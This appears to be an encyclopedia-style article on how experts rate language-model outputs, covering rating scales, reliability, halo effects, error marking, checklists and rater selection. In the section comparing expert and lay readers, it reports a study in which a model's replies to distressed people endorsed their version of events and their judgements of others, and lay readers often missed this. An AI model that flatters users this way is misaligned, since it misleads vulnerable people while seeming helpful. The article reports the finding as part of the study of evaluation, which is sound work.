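# Expert Ratings of Language-Model Outputs: Rating Scales, Blinded Comparison, Time-Saving Estimates and Their Reliability

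## What an expert rating study measures

In an expert rating study, people with professional knowledge of a subject judge the outputs of a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request. These expert raters score each output on one or more criteria, such as fluency, correctness or usefulness, and may also score text written by a person for comparison. Medicine took up the method quickly. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) searched for health-care studies of this kind going back to 2016. They found none that qualified from before 2023, six from that year, 32 from 2024 and 33 from the first seven months of 2025.

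### From requests to a claim

A study starts with a set of requests, which limits what the result can be about. Thirty questions on steel connections, for example, give no information about drainage. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat this as a sampling problem in *Position*, which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to generative AI. The evaluator has to define the population of requests that matters and then decide how to sample from it. Next, the models answer the requests. A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same request, so each answer is one sample from many possible ones. Specialists then read and score the answers, the researchers average the scores over raters and requests, and someone makes a claim based on the averages.

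In an invented example, an engineering firm wants to choose between two language models, A and B. It puts thirty technical questions from its own projects to both models, which gives sixty answers. Twelve of its engineers give answers separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency, correctness and usefulness, then estimate how much time each answer would have saved them. If every engineer read every answer, the firm would collect 2,160 scores and 720 time estimates. At five minutes per answer, this would take each engineer five hours, so the firm may well prefer to divide the answers among them. It then averages the scores and reports, for example, that model A is more useful than model B.

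That announcement goes well beyond the data. The firm recorded how useful twelve engineers thought sixty answers were, on one reading and with one wording of the rating question. To conclude that "model A is more useful", it has to assume that other engineers would give similar scores, that future questions will resemble these thirty, that the models would do about as well if asked again, and that engineers can tell how useful an answer will be by reading it. The firm can partly check the first assumption by computing how closely its twelve engineers' scores agree. To check the last, someone has to use the answers in real work.

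### Why ask experts at all

A computer can mark answers cheaply and consistently when an answer key exists, but many professional questions have no key. Two engineers can write quite different but acceptable replies to the same question about a foundation, and a reply that is true in general can be wrong for the site. According to Yang and colleagues, health researchers turn to human raters because matching outputs against predefined answers allows objective comparison but doesn't assess whether an answer fits the context or whether anyone could use it.

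BLEU and ROUGE, two of the oldest automatic scores for free text, measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores often miss the qualities that matter most in a specialised field. A wrong load factor, for instance, changes only one number in a paragraph, so it barely affects the word overlap.

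Ordinary readers cost less than engineers and can judge how clear an answer is, but they often can't judge whether it is right. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026), a test of language models on Hong Kong's fire safety rules, experts generally rated the models much higher for clarity than for accuracy. The answers could sound professional and still contain wrong facts, and a reader without the experts' training would have had little reason to mark them down.

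Experts are expensive, though, and they tire. Szymanski spent twelve weeks in a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching specialists who helped the team reported fatigue with repetitive tasks, and the team ended up combining their reviews with the developers' judgement and scores from another language model. Expense and fatigue probably largely explain why expert panels are small.

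### Where fluency and adequacy ratings came from

The practice of scoring how a text reads separately from what it conveys began in machine translation about sixty years ago. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes a trial that the psychologist John B. Carroll ran for a US advisory committee on language processing. Carroll reasoned that a translation could be clear but unfaithful to the original, so he had raters score intelligibility and fidelity separately, on nine-point scales. He used six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen readers of scientific Russian each scored 144 sentences. They knew that machines had made some of the translations but not which ones, and no rater saw two versions of the same sentence.

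Among the undergraduates, the best human translation averaged 8.30 for intelligibility, and the three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Carroll concluded that raters could assess translations very consistently, and he advised using at least three or four raters. The averaged intelligibility and fidelity scores were so highly correlated that they separated the six translations in the same way and to the same extent. The readers of Russian, the closest to experts in the trial, separated the translations no better than the undergraduates did.

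The terms "adequacy" and "fluency" came into use through a programme of ARPA, the US defence research agency that is now DARPA. In 1992 its evaluators convened panels of professional translators to grade machine output by a standard government scheme for grading human translators. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that ARPA gave up the panels because it was very hard to get enough translators of a given language pair to commit a week or more, and harder still to bring them to a consensus. ARPA replaced the panels with two tasks that any literate English speaker could do. For adequacy, raters judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation was present in the machine's version. For fluency, they saw only the machine's version and judged, sentence by sentence, whether it read like good English. Each judgement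 *j* ran from 1 to 5, and a passage's score was the average of (*j* − 1)/(5 − 1), so a 4 counted as 0.75. In the January 1994 round, thirty raters made an average of 769 judgements each in a single day.

These ratings were first used to avoid the need for experts. That worked because a professional translator had already supplied the expertise, so a rater who knew no French only had to compare two English texts. The engineering firm has no such reference text for its thirty questions. Its questionnaire replaces adequacy with "correctness", which the engineer has to judge from their own knowledge, a much harder task than comparing two texts.

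The overlap Carroll found between the two scores also appeared in later work. By 2007, five-point scales for fluency and adequacy were the most widely used method in the field. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found that people's scores on the two scales were so highly correlated that the researchers suspected the distinction might be false. Some of that correlation may be real, since a system that translates badly tends to write badly too, but some could come from raters mistaking smooth sentences for accurate ones. The Hong Kong result does not rule this out, because experts can score accuracy lower than clarity overall and still give higher accuracy scores to the answers that read best.

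### Reliability and validity

Any score can be assessed separately for reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the same outputs would get the same scores from other raters, or from the same raters on another day. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

A bathroom scale can be consistent but inaccurate. Yorkin, Spaccarotella and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and consistency of weights provided by home bathroom scales*, asked people to bring in their scales from home and tested 61 of them twice with certified weights. The repeat readings nearly always matched, differing on average by about 0.11 kg for every 45.4 kg of load. Yet the 18 dial scales showed an average of 49.1 kg under a 50 kg weight, and their errors were statistically significant at every weight tested. Averaging ten readings from such a scale would not help, because the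 error is the same each time.

Raters can share an error in the same way, and a little arithmetic shows why reliability figures don't expose it. Suppose that a score is the sum of three parts: *Q*, the real quality of the output; *s*, a leaning that all the raters share, for instance towards confident prose; and *e*, noise that changes from rater to rater. Suppose also that the three vary independently. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur with other raters drawn from the same pool:

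reliability = (Var *Q* + Var *s*) / (Var *Q* + Var *s* + Var *e*)

The numerator of reliability includes the variance from the raters' shared leaning as well as the variance from real quality. In a made-up example where quality has a variance of 0.3, noise has a variance of 0.4 and there is no shared leaning, reliability is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Adding a shared leaning with a variance of 0.3 raises reliability to 0.6/1.0, or 0.60, even though it makes the scores a worse guide to quality.

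In the invented study, one of model A's answers might be well organised and cite a design standard by number, but rely on an edition that the standards body has since withdrawn. If none of the engineers looks up the edition, they might all give the answer 5 for correctness, agreeing perfectly on a wrong score. A study still needs reliable ratings, because scores that depend mostly on who gave them can't track quality, but reliability doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct.

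The scale testers had certified weights, but the firm has no equivalent to check its ratings against. Wallach and colleagues argue that this problem applies to generative AI in general, because the concepts evaluators care about are abstract and there are no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check a measurement against. They recommend separating arguments about the concept, such as whether "correct" should include being up to date, from arguments about the instrument, such as whether a 1-to-5 question put to busy engineers captures the definition the firm settled on. Evidence of validity has to come from several sources, such as whether the scores agree with other measures of the same thing and whether they predict what happens later. It also has to be gathered for each new use, because scores that work well for patients' questions may not work for engineers' questions.

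### Common practice in 71 health-care studies

Yang and colleagues give the clearest picture of what researchers do, at least in health care. Their scoping review, which maps how a field works without grading the quality of each study, covers 26 clinical studies and 45 in public health. "Reliability" in its title refers to whether a model's answers can be trusted, not whether the scores would repeat. Of the 71 studies, 70 tested some version of ChatGPT. The review stops at July 2025, so it is better evidence about method than about current models.

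Twenty-two studies used one or two raters, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more. The review gives no panel size for the other three. Nearly a third of the studies had fewer than the three or four raters that Carroll thought necessary in 1966. A study with only one rater cannot measure agreement between raters. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Only nine studies, all in public health, mixed clinicians with others, such as patients or students.

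The most common format, used in 24 studies, was the five-point Likert item, a question answered on a short ordered scale. Another 23 studies used a rubric the researchers had made themselves, and only two used a previously validated instrument by itself. The criteria varied more than the formats, and the reviewers had to sort many different names for them into six groups.

| Criterion | What raters judged | Studies (of 71) |
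|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual correctness, agreement with guidelines, currency, soundness of sources | 56 |
| Relevance | Whether the answer meets the question, fits the context and can be acted on | 38 |
| Completeness | Whether the necessary points and enough detail are there | 37 |
| Clarity | Whether the intended reader can follow it | 27 |
| Safety | Potential for harm or confusion, presence of warnings | 18 |
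| Consistency | Stability over repeated requests, absence of contradictions | 13 |

Accuracy was the most common criterion, but ten studies that defined their criteria included none that the reviewers classed as accuracy. Twenty studies had a criterion for whether a reader could act on the answer, which comes closest to what the engineering firm means by usefulness.

Researchers in both fields were fairly open about their studies' weaknesses, and most often named the subjectivity of the raters. Clinical researchers mentioned having too few raters second most often, while public health researchers relatively often mentioned a narrow choice of raters and a lack of standard measures. Some reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently, struggled to distinguish neighbouring points on the scale, or had too little training. The counts include only limitations that researchers volunteered,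 so they partly reflect how candid the researchers were, and a study that mentions no problem may not have looked for one.

Yang and colleagues criticize studies in which clinicians scored how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would seem to a patient, because patients are better placed to judge this. They also found that five studies did not define their criteria, and that researchers who defined "usefulness" took it to mean relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others.

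## Writing the questions and the rating scale

Researchers who study text generation were naming their criteria inconsistently well before medicine took up expert ratings. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 and found 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, under 204 different names. It grouped the evaluations by what raters had actually judged and identified 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" was used for 15 different criteria or mixtures of criteria, including grammar, readability and whether a person could have written the text, and "correctness" was used for four. The papers gave no definition of the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and did not print the question that raters answered in 311.

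The exact counts are slightly uncertain. In a trial run, nine of the researchers independently identified the criterion each evaluation had measured, and their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was low partly because the papers were unclear, and even specialists with the full text often couldn't tell what the raters had judged. The list of named qualities has also kept growing. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, tried to fit the criteria from 3,334 more recent papers into a taxonomy of 111 qualities and had to add six.

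### Defining the three criteria

The rating a text gets for fluency can depend on how the instructions define the term. Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025), in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, asked raters about grammar, spelling, punctuation, conventional use of terms and whether a native speaker could interpret the text. The instructions in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) define fluency as how smoothly and naturally a response reads. A stilted paragraph with no mistakes would get full marks under the first definition but not under the second.

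Telling raters what to ignore also helps. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to judge fluency without considering factual accuracy, helpfulness or whether the text sounds formal or casual. Human raters could use the same list.

Correctness has to be judged against something. Howcroft and colleagues distinguish correctness relative to the input from correctness relative to the outside world. A summary can match a soil report perfectly and still be wrong about the soil if the report is wrong. The engineering firm in the invented study cares about the outside world, and its definition of correctness needs to specify a date because design standards change.

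A question about usefulness needs to specify a person and a task. Otherwise, raters may judge other qualities instead, which may be why the health-care studies in the last section defined usefulness as relevance, completeness or clarity. An answer with a mistake can still save an engineer an hour by pointing to the right clause, and even a flawless answer is no use to someone who already knew what it says.

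| Criterion | What the engineer judges | What the engineer ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How easily a colleague could read the answer: grammar, spelling, normal technical terms, sentences that connect | Whether it is true, complete or relevant; tone |
| Correctness | Whether the facts, calculations and citations are right for this project, under the standards in force on a stated date | Style, length, confidence of wording |
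| Usefulness | How far the answer would take a particular kind of engineer towards finishing a particular task, allowing for the checking and correcting it needs | How impressive it is for a machine |

The definitions leave some decisions open. For example, the firm has to choose whether a missing warning counts against correctness or only against usefulness. Either choice is defensible, as long as all twelve engineers apply the same one.

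### Turning a criterion into a question

Suppose the firm's first draft asks its engineers how far they agree that "The answer is clear, accurate and helpful", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An engineer who finds an answer clear but wrong has no good way to reply. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty questions that mixed two to four criteria like this. They cite evidence that replies to such questions vary more, because raters weigh the qualities differently, and that separate questions may work better.

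Splitting the statement into three gives one Likert item per criterion. The firm could also ask several questions about each criterion and add up the replies, which makes a Likert scale in the strict sense and averages out some of the noise. In the last section's example, quality had a variance of 0.3 and noise a variance of 0.4, for a reliability of 0.43. If all the noise came from how a rater read one question, averaging four questions with independent noise would cut the noise variance to 0.1 and raise reliability to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The real gain would be smaller, since a strict engineer is strict on all four questions. Each engineer would also have to give 720 scores instead of 180. For a panel that already tires easily, one well-written question per criterion is probably the better choice.

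The number of points on a rating scale may have received more attention than it deserves. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews the survey literature and finds it inconclusive. Extra points made scores more consistent in some studies, while very fine scales made them less consistent in others. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test in which twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, including summaries and chatbot answers, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

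For the students as a panel, the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items) was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales. Averaging over twelve people hides most of the difference between scales, and the equivalent figures for a single student are roughly 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was also highest on 0–5, at 0.853, and lowest on 0–10, at 0.805. But 0–10 came out best on the 25 items from a chatbot benchmark, which were the items most like the firm's questions. Li and colleagues also let raters use fractions on every scale, so their result concerns the range of numbers offered and is little help in deciding how many choices a rater should have.

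The scale also affects the scores that models give. Jo and colleagues had five language models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length, moved a text's score by about a tenth of the full range on average, and moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds. A tenth of the range is 0.4 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which could easily exceed the gap between two good models. Some scores rise and others fall, so the shifts partly cancel out when averaged over many texts. Still, the firm should score both models on the same scale and be careful when comparing its averages with those from a study that used a different scale.

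*Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging creativity did better with a five-point scale than with a three-point or seven-point one. But the correlation with five points was only 0.22, which is weak evidence for preferring that scale.

The meaning raters give to the points on a scale probably matters more than the number of points. In a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues describe, people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the two ends were the same. With negative numbers, they read the bottom of the scale as the opposite of the quality instead of its absence. This distinction matters when rating usefulness, because an answer that sends an engineer in the wrong direction is worse than no answer. The firm can avoid the ambiguity by describing every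 point in words, for instance "would have cost me time" at the bottom and "no help" just above it. In their health-care review, Yang and colleagues recommend defining each score level and giving raters an example response for it.

If the midpoint has no description, a 3 can mean "average", "good in parts" or "I don't know". In experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, a sizeable share of survey respondents chose a middle option when one was available and picked a side when it wasn't. Six of the 71 health-care studies used a six-point scale, which has no middle. Describing every level mostly solves the problem, because the middle level then has a stated meaning like the others.

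Agree/disagree wording is prone to acquiescence, which means that some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. This inflates claims such as "our engineers agreed that the answers were correct". It does less damage to a comparison between models A and B, because it affects both models' ratings in the same way. Disagreement can also be hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees that an answer is "fairly complete" might think it very complete or hardly complete at all. A direct question, such as "How complete is the answer?", avoids both problems. Willem Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in 2010 and found that direct questions produced better data.

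A "cannot judge" option can keep uninformed guesses out of the average. Suppose eight of the twelve engineers think an answer about drainage deserves a 2, while the other four know nothing about drainage and play safe with a 3. Without the option, the average would be 2.33, although everyone qualified to judge gave a 2. The risk is that raters use the option to skip hard work. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments in household surveys and found that leaving out a "no opinion" option did not make people's answers any worse, which suggests that many who choose it do have an opinion. But those surveys asked members of the public about their attitudes, and it is clearer whether an engineer knows about drainage than whether someone has an opinion. Asking for a short reason should discourage casual use, and the firm should report how often raters chose the option for each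 model.

### The halo effect

This wording does not stop raters from letting their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. In expert rating studies, the main worry is that a fluent or confident answer will get a higher score for correctness than it deserves.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a bad impression of one quality affects ratings of others. Their raters were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. One group marked each output yes or no for ten kinds of error, including factual ones, and a separate group gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers hid among the outputs some that the same model had written in reply to a different request. Answering the wrong request makes an output irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions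 told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked factual errors and self-contradictions more often in the mismatched answers, so the irrelevance had apparently affected their other judgments.

The researchers then varied the tone. They gave the models a hidden instruction to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, or in an authoritative and persuasive way. Two further instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Crowdworkers annotated 1,500 outputs. Because tone might change the true number of errors, the three researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Leaving out cases where the model refused to answer, the results for factual errors were:

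| Tone of the output | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative outputs were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked them as wrong less than a third as often. The researchers' figures are rough, since 300 examples across five styles is about sixty per style, and the researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers in all three rows of the table, and the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for small samples to explain. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, although this doesn't show which causes which.

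The crowdworkers were not specialists. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably didn't. An engineer will recognise more errors on sight but still has to look up an obscure clause, and may be just as tempted as a crowdworker to trust a confident sentence. Later work suggests that replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem. In their review of research on language models as judges, Li and colleagues list a preference for fluent style over factual accuracy among the known biases.

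Fluency ratings have become less informative. Crowdworkers found language errors in only about 1% of Hosking's first set of outputs, and Yang, Feldhus and colleagues report that researchers on dialogue systems now ask about fluency much less often. The question may still be worth keeping, because it lets raters record that they liked the writing before they score anything else.

### Question order and a trial run

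Markle and colleagues ordered the questions to keep judgements of fluency and adequacy separate. They were testing systems that turn diagrams of meaning into sentences, and their raters were six college students, each working in their native English or Chinese. The students scored fluency first, without a reference sentence, and then saw the reference and scored adequacy. Both questions had four levels, each with a description, and the instructions for adequacy were to disregard grammar and spelling.

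The average correlation between raters was 0.72 for English fluency and 0.78 for English adequacy, and somewhat lower for Chinese. That is respectable agreement, but it doesn't show that the order prevented a halo, since the researchers did not try the reverse order on another group. Raters who haven't seen the reference can't lower a sentence's fluency score because it got the meaning wrong. They may still give a smooth sentence too much credit for adequacy, though the reference helps by giving them something definite to compare it with. The firm can get a similar benefit by having engineers score fluency on a first reading, then open the relevant standard and score correctness.

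Any overall or usefulness score should come last. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups of raters, one of which had just checked for specific errors. That group's scores followed the errors more closely. The researchers treat this as priming bias, in which earlier questions influence a later answer, but it may suit a firm that wants usefulness scores to reflect mistakes. Every engineer should get the questions in the same order, because varying the order would add noise to the ratings.

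A small trial will reveal most of the faults in a questionnaire, but researchers often skip it. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) found that none of the research groups it surveyed had tested their set-up beforehand. Howcroft and colleagues did test theirs, and they rewrote their guidelines for classifying papers between two trials. Agreement on which type of rating instrument a paper had used rose from 0.08 to 0.39, but agreement on which criterion it had measured fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The two trials aren't strictly comparable, but it looks as if better instructions could fix only the first question.

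People also change their minds about what matters once they see real outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, lay users and five language models to write criteria for judging a model's answers, once after reading only the request and again after reading the answer. The criteria changed between rounds, and in the second all three groups converged on features that were present in the answer. So the people writing criteria for a trial need to see real outputs from both models, or the criteria will end up fitting features typical of one model's outputs.

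The firm could run a trial in which three engineers score six answers that are not among the sixty, then discuss every score that differs by two points or more. One of the six should be well written but contain a wrong load factor that the organisers have inserted on purpose. If no engineer gives that answer a lower correctness score, the question isn't getting them to check. The published report should include the final wording, and *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a standard form for recording it.

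### Marking errors

A study can ask raters to find errors and then calculate a score from them, rather than ask for an impression of correctness. Translation researchers have developed this approach furthest, in a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each error, assigns it a type such as mistranslation or punctuation, and labels it major or minor. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators apply MQM to the leading systems from an international translation competition. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowdworkers who had scored them before, and rated human translations clearly above machine translations.

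Other people can check an error list more easily than a score. An engineer can look up a load factor that a colleague has highlighted, but has little to discuss if they simply disagree about a 3. Listing errors takes more effort, however. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that vague criteria can lower agreement between raters, while well-specified ones take more work. Translation researchers have since looked for a less laborious method. In 2024 the organisers of WMT, the field's yearly competition, moved most of its language pairs to error span annotation, in which raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without classifying them by type, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

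The weights are also a value judgement. If a major error counts for 5 points and a minor one for 1, an answer whose only fault is a dangerous load factor gets the same penalty as an answer with five clumsy but harmless statements, and few engineers would accept that. Longer answers also have more room for errors, but dividing the penalty by the number of words would reward padding. Length is hardly a problem when rating translations, because translations of the same passage are all about equally long.

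### Yes/no checklists

With a checklist, specialists decide in advance what a good answer to each request must contain, and the rater only marks which items are present. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something an answer should not do, and a language model judges which criteria the answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

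For one of the firm's questions, a checklist might give 7 points for the right load factor, 5 for naming the current standard and 3 for advising a site check, and subtract 6 for relying on a withdrawn edition. An answer that gives the right factor and advises a site check, but relies on the withdrawn edition, scores 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 out of 15, or 0.27. With the checklist, an engineer who would have rated this answer 5 on first impression has to check which edition it uses.

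*RubricsTree* (2026) reports that its checklist of yes/no criteria raised the agreement between an automated evaluator and six clinical experts to an intraclass correlation of 0.876, from 0.291 with a set of general principles already used in industry. The two systems differ in more than the answer format, so the gain can't be attributed to the yes/no questions alone. Jo and colleagues tested a different kind of "rubric", which asked models to score several aspects of a text on the same numerical scale before giving a final number. This did not make the scores more consistent from one scale to another.

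A yes/no format doesn't by itself stop raters from missing errors. Hosking's crowdworkers missed so many while answering a yes/no question, "Is the response factually incorrect?" A question about one particular load factor works better because it tells the rater where to look, but it covers only what somebody thought of in advance. A model that invents an unexpected regulation loses no points unless the checklist also has a general item for other errors. Somebody also has to write a new checklist for every request, which might take a senior engineer several days for thirty requests. Only two of the 71 health-care studies relied on a checklist alone.

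Checklists need weights, just as error marking does. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) avoids weights by keeping the criteria separate. Its method rules out a system only if another does better under every way of valuing the criteria that is consistent with the data. It uses only the order of human ratings and doesn't assume equal steps between them. The method may therefore find no winner. If model A reads better and model B makes fewer mistakes, it rules out neither, and the firm has to decide which quality matters more to it.

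### The firm's question, rewritten

The firm can borrow from all of these methods without adopting any of them whole. In place of "The answer is clear, accurate and helpful", engineers would first score fluency. They would then get a separate question on correctness:

> Check the answer against the project brief and the design standards in force on 1 September 2026. What is the most serious error of fact, calculation or citation that you found?
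>
> - 4: None
> - 3: An error that needs a small correction and would not change the design
> - 2: An error that would make a colleague redo part of the work
> - 1: An error that could lead to an unsafe or unlawful design
> - Cannot judge (say which part of the answer, and why)
>
> Copy out the error and name the clause or calculation that shows it is wrong.

When the worst error sets the score, good paragraphs can't make up for a dangerous mistake. An answer with ten small slips also gets the same 3 as an answer with one, which the firm can accept if it cares mainly about safety. A 4 means only that the engineer found no errors, not that the answer is right. The engineer rates usefulness last, for a named reader and task: "How far would this answer take a graduate engineer towards a finished connection design?" The estimate of time saved needs its own wording.

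The new question takes longer to answer. If looking up clauses triples the time per answer, each engineer would need fifteen hours to read all sixty answers, and the firm would almost certainly have to divide them among the engineers.

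## Choosing the experts and dividing the outputs among them

Before dividing the sixty answers among its twelve engineers, the firm has to decide who is qualified to judge each question, because an engineer who designs steel frames may know little about drainage.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. For *RAVEL* (2026), a test of how well language models write, the researchers hired 36 people as writing experts. All had at least a bachelor's degree, but seven had engineering backgrounds. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) set a clearer standard in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, and listed each person's education, years of experience and familiarity with AI. The dietitians' experience ranged from two to thirty years.

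Long experience doesn't guarantee current knowledge. A senior engineer who has designed hundreds of connections under an edition of the standard that has since been withdrawn could mark a correct answer as wrong. Licensed professionals also know some areas of their profession better than others. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) addressed this by having 149 practising US physicians judge answers only to questions in their own specialty.

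A screening test can check ability directly. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) recruited 23 essay raters with humanities backgrounds and first had them grade essays of known quality, including one by a professional essayist and one by a middle-school pupil. This would catch a careless rater, but the gap in quality is so wide that passing is little evidence that someone can tell which of two competent essays is better. The firm could set a harder test, using two well-written answers, one with a planted mistake, and let only the engineers who find the mistake score correctness.

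Some evidence suggests that seniority matters. For *DepreSym* (2023), a psychologist, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student judged the results of 37 search systems that looked for signs of depression in text. Ranking the systems by the psychologist's judgements alone gave almost the same order as the three people's consensus, with a correlation of 0.98. The postdoctoral researcher's ranking was the next closest, followed by the student's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the psychologist had helped to form the consensus and the other two may have deferred to the specialist.

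An expert on one criterion can also be a poor judge of another. Specialists, for example, find it hard to read a text as if they didn't already know its content. Yet in *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecologists scored ninety answers for both accuracy and understandability. Yang and colleagues criticized other health-care studies for the same mismatch between raters and criteria. A possible consequence appears in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand, although with so few raters this result is only suggestive.

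*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* used more suitable raters for understandability. Its 21 participants had no medical training, and they rated the best model's simplified reports 4.4 on average, against 1.5 for the originals. Patients are less useful as judges of accuracy. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, experts rated the answers 4.1 for accuracy on average, and only 3.7 in the weakest scenario, while the ten patients found the answers trustworthy in every case.

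At the firm, almost any colleague can score fluency, but only an engineer who currently works on the topic can score correctness. Choosing who should score usefulness to a graduate engineer is harder, because graduates know best what would help them but may rate a wrong answer as very helpful. The firm could show them the senior engineers' corrections before asking for their ratings.

### Experts and lay readers on the same outputs

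Experts are expensive, but ordinary readers can miss differences that experts notice. In 2021 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues found that crowdworkers couldn't distinguish stories by people from stories by GPT-2, an early language model, whereas English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. For *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023), Chiang and Lee hired three English teachers, who also preferred the human stories. On average, the teachers rated the human stories 3.78 for enjoyability and GPT-2's stories 2.59.

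The faults of recent models are often harder to see than those of GPT-2, which wrote badly enough for a teacher to notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Users Cannot See*, which studied replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to distressed people's posts on Reddit. Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults looked for specific behaviours in the replies, including endorsement, where the model agreed with the poster's version of events or judgement of other people. By majority vote, the lay readers caught only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, but 86% of the cases of comforting. They also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although friend-style replies tend to contain more endorsement.

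The trained annotators also found endorsement difficult. Their agreement with each other was only 0.40 out of 1, and the lay readers' average agreed with the annotators' average about as well, at 0.41. Averaging the judgments of several lay readers therefore made up for some of what individual readers missed.

Szymanski and colleagues compared expert and lay readers indirectly, through their agreement with GPT-4. Dietitians, psychologists, lay readers and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to 25 requests in each field. GPT-4's choices matched those of lay readers 80% of the time in both fields, but matched the experts' only 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health. The gaps amount to four or five requests per field, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experts' comments are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition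 they probably had based on a few vague symptoms, which a lay reader could easily mistake for helpfulness.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports the starkest difference between experts and crowdworkers. It reanalyses an older dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 news summaries. The two panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between 0.006 and 0.072 across four criteria. But the crowdworkers agreed fairly well with each other, and one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Which system wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce.

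A company that had used only the crowd would have seen fairly good reliability but learned nothing about which system was better. A result this extreme needs repeating on other data, however, because the two panels followed different procedures, and the same pattern would appear if someone had accidentally matched the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same articles.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a smaller difference between experts and crowdworkers in ratings of 200 supportive conversations written by people. Across 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 among experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers, who gave more generous scores. Experts agreed well on visible behaviour such as giving practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the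 other person's experiences (0.29). Expertise seems to help most when the criterion is clear and the fault isn't obvious from the text. Engineering correctness meets both conditions, so the firm shouldn't use crowdworkers to judge it.

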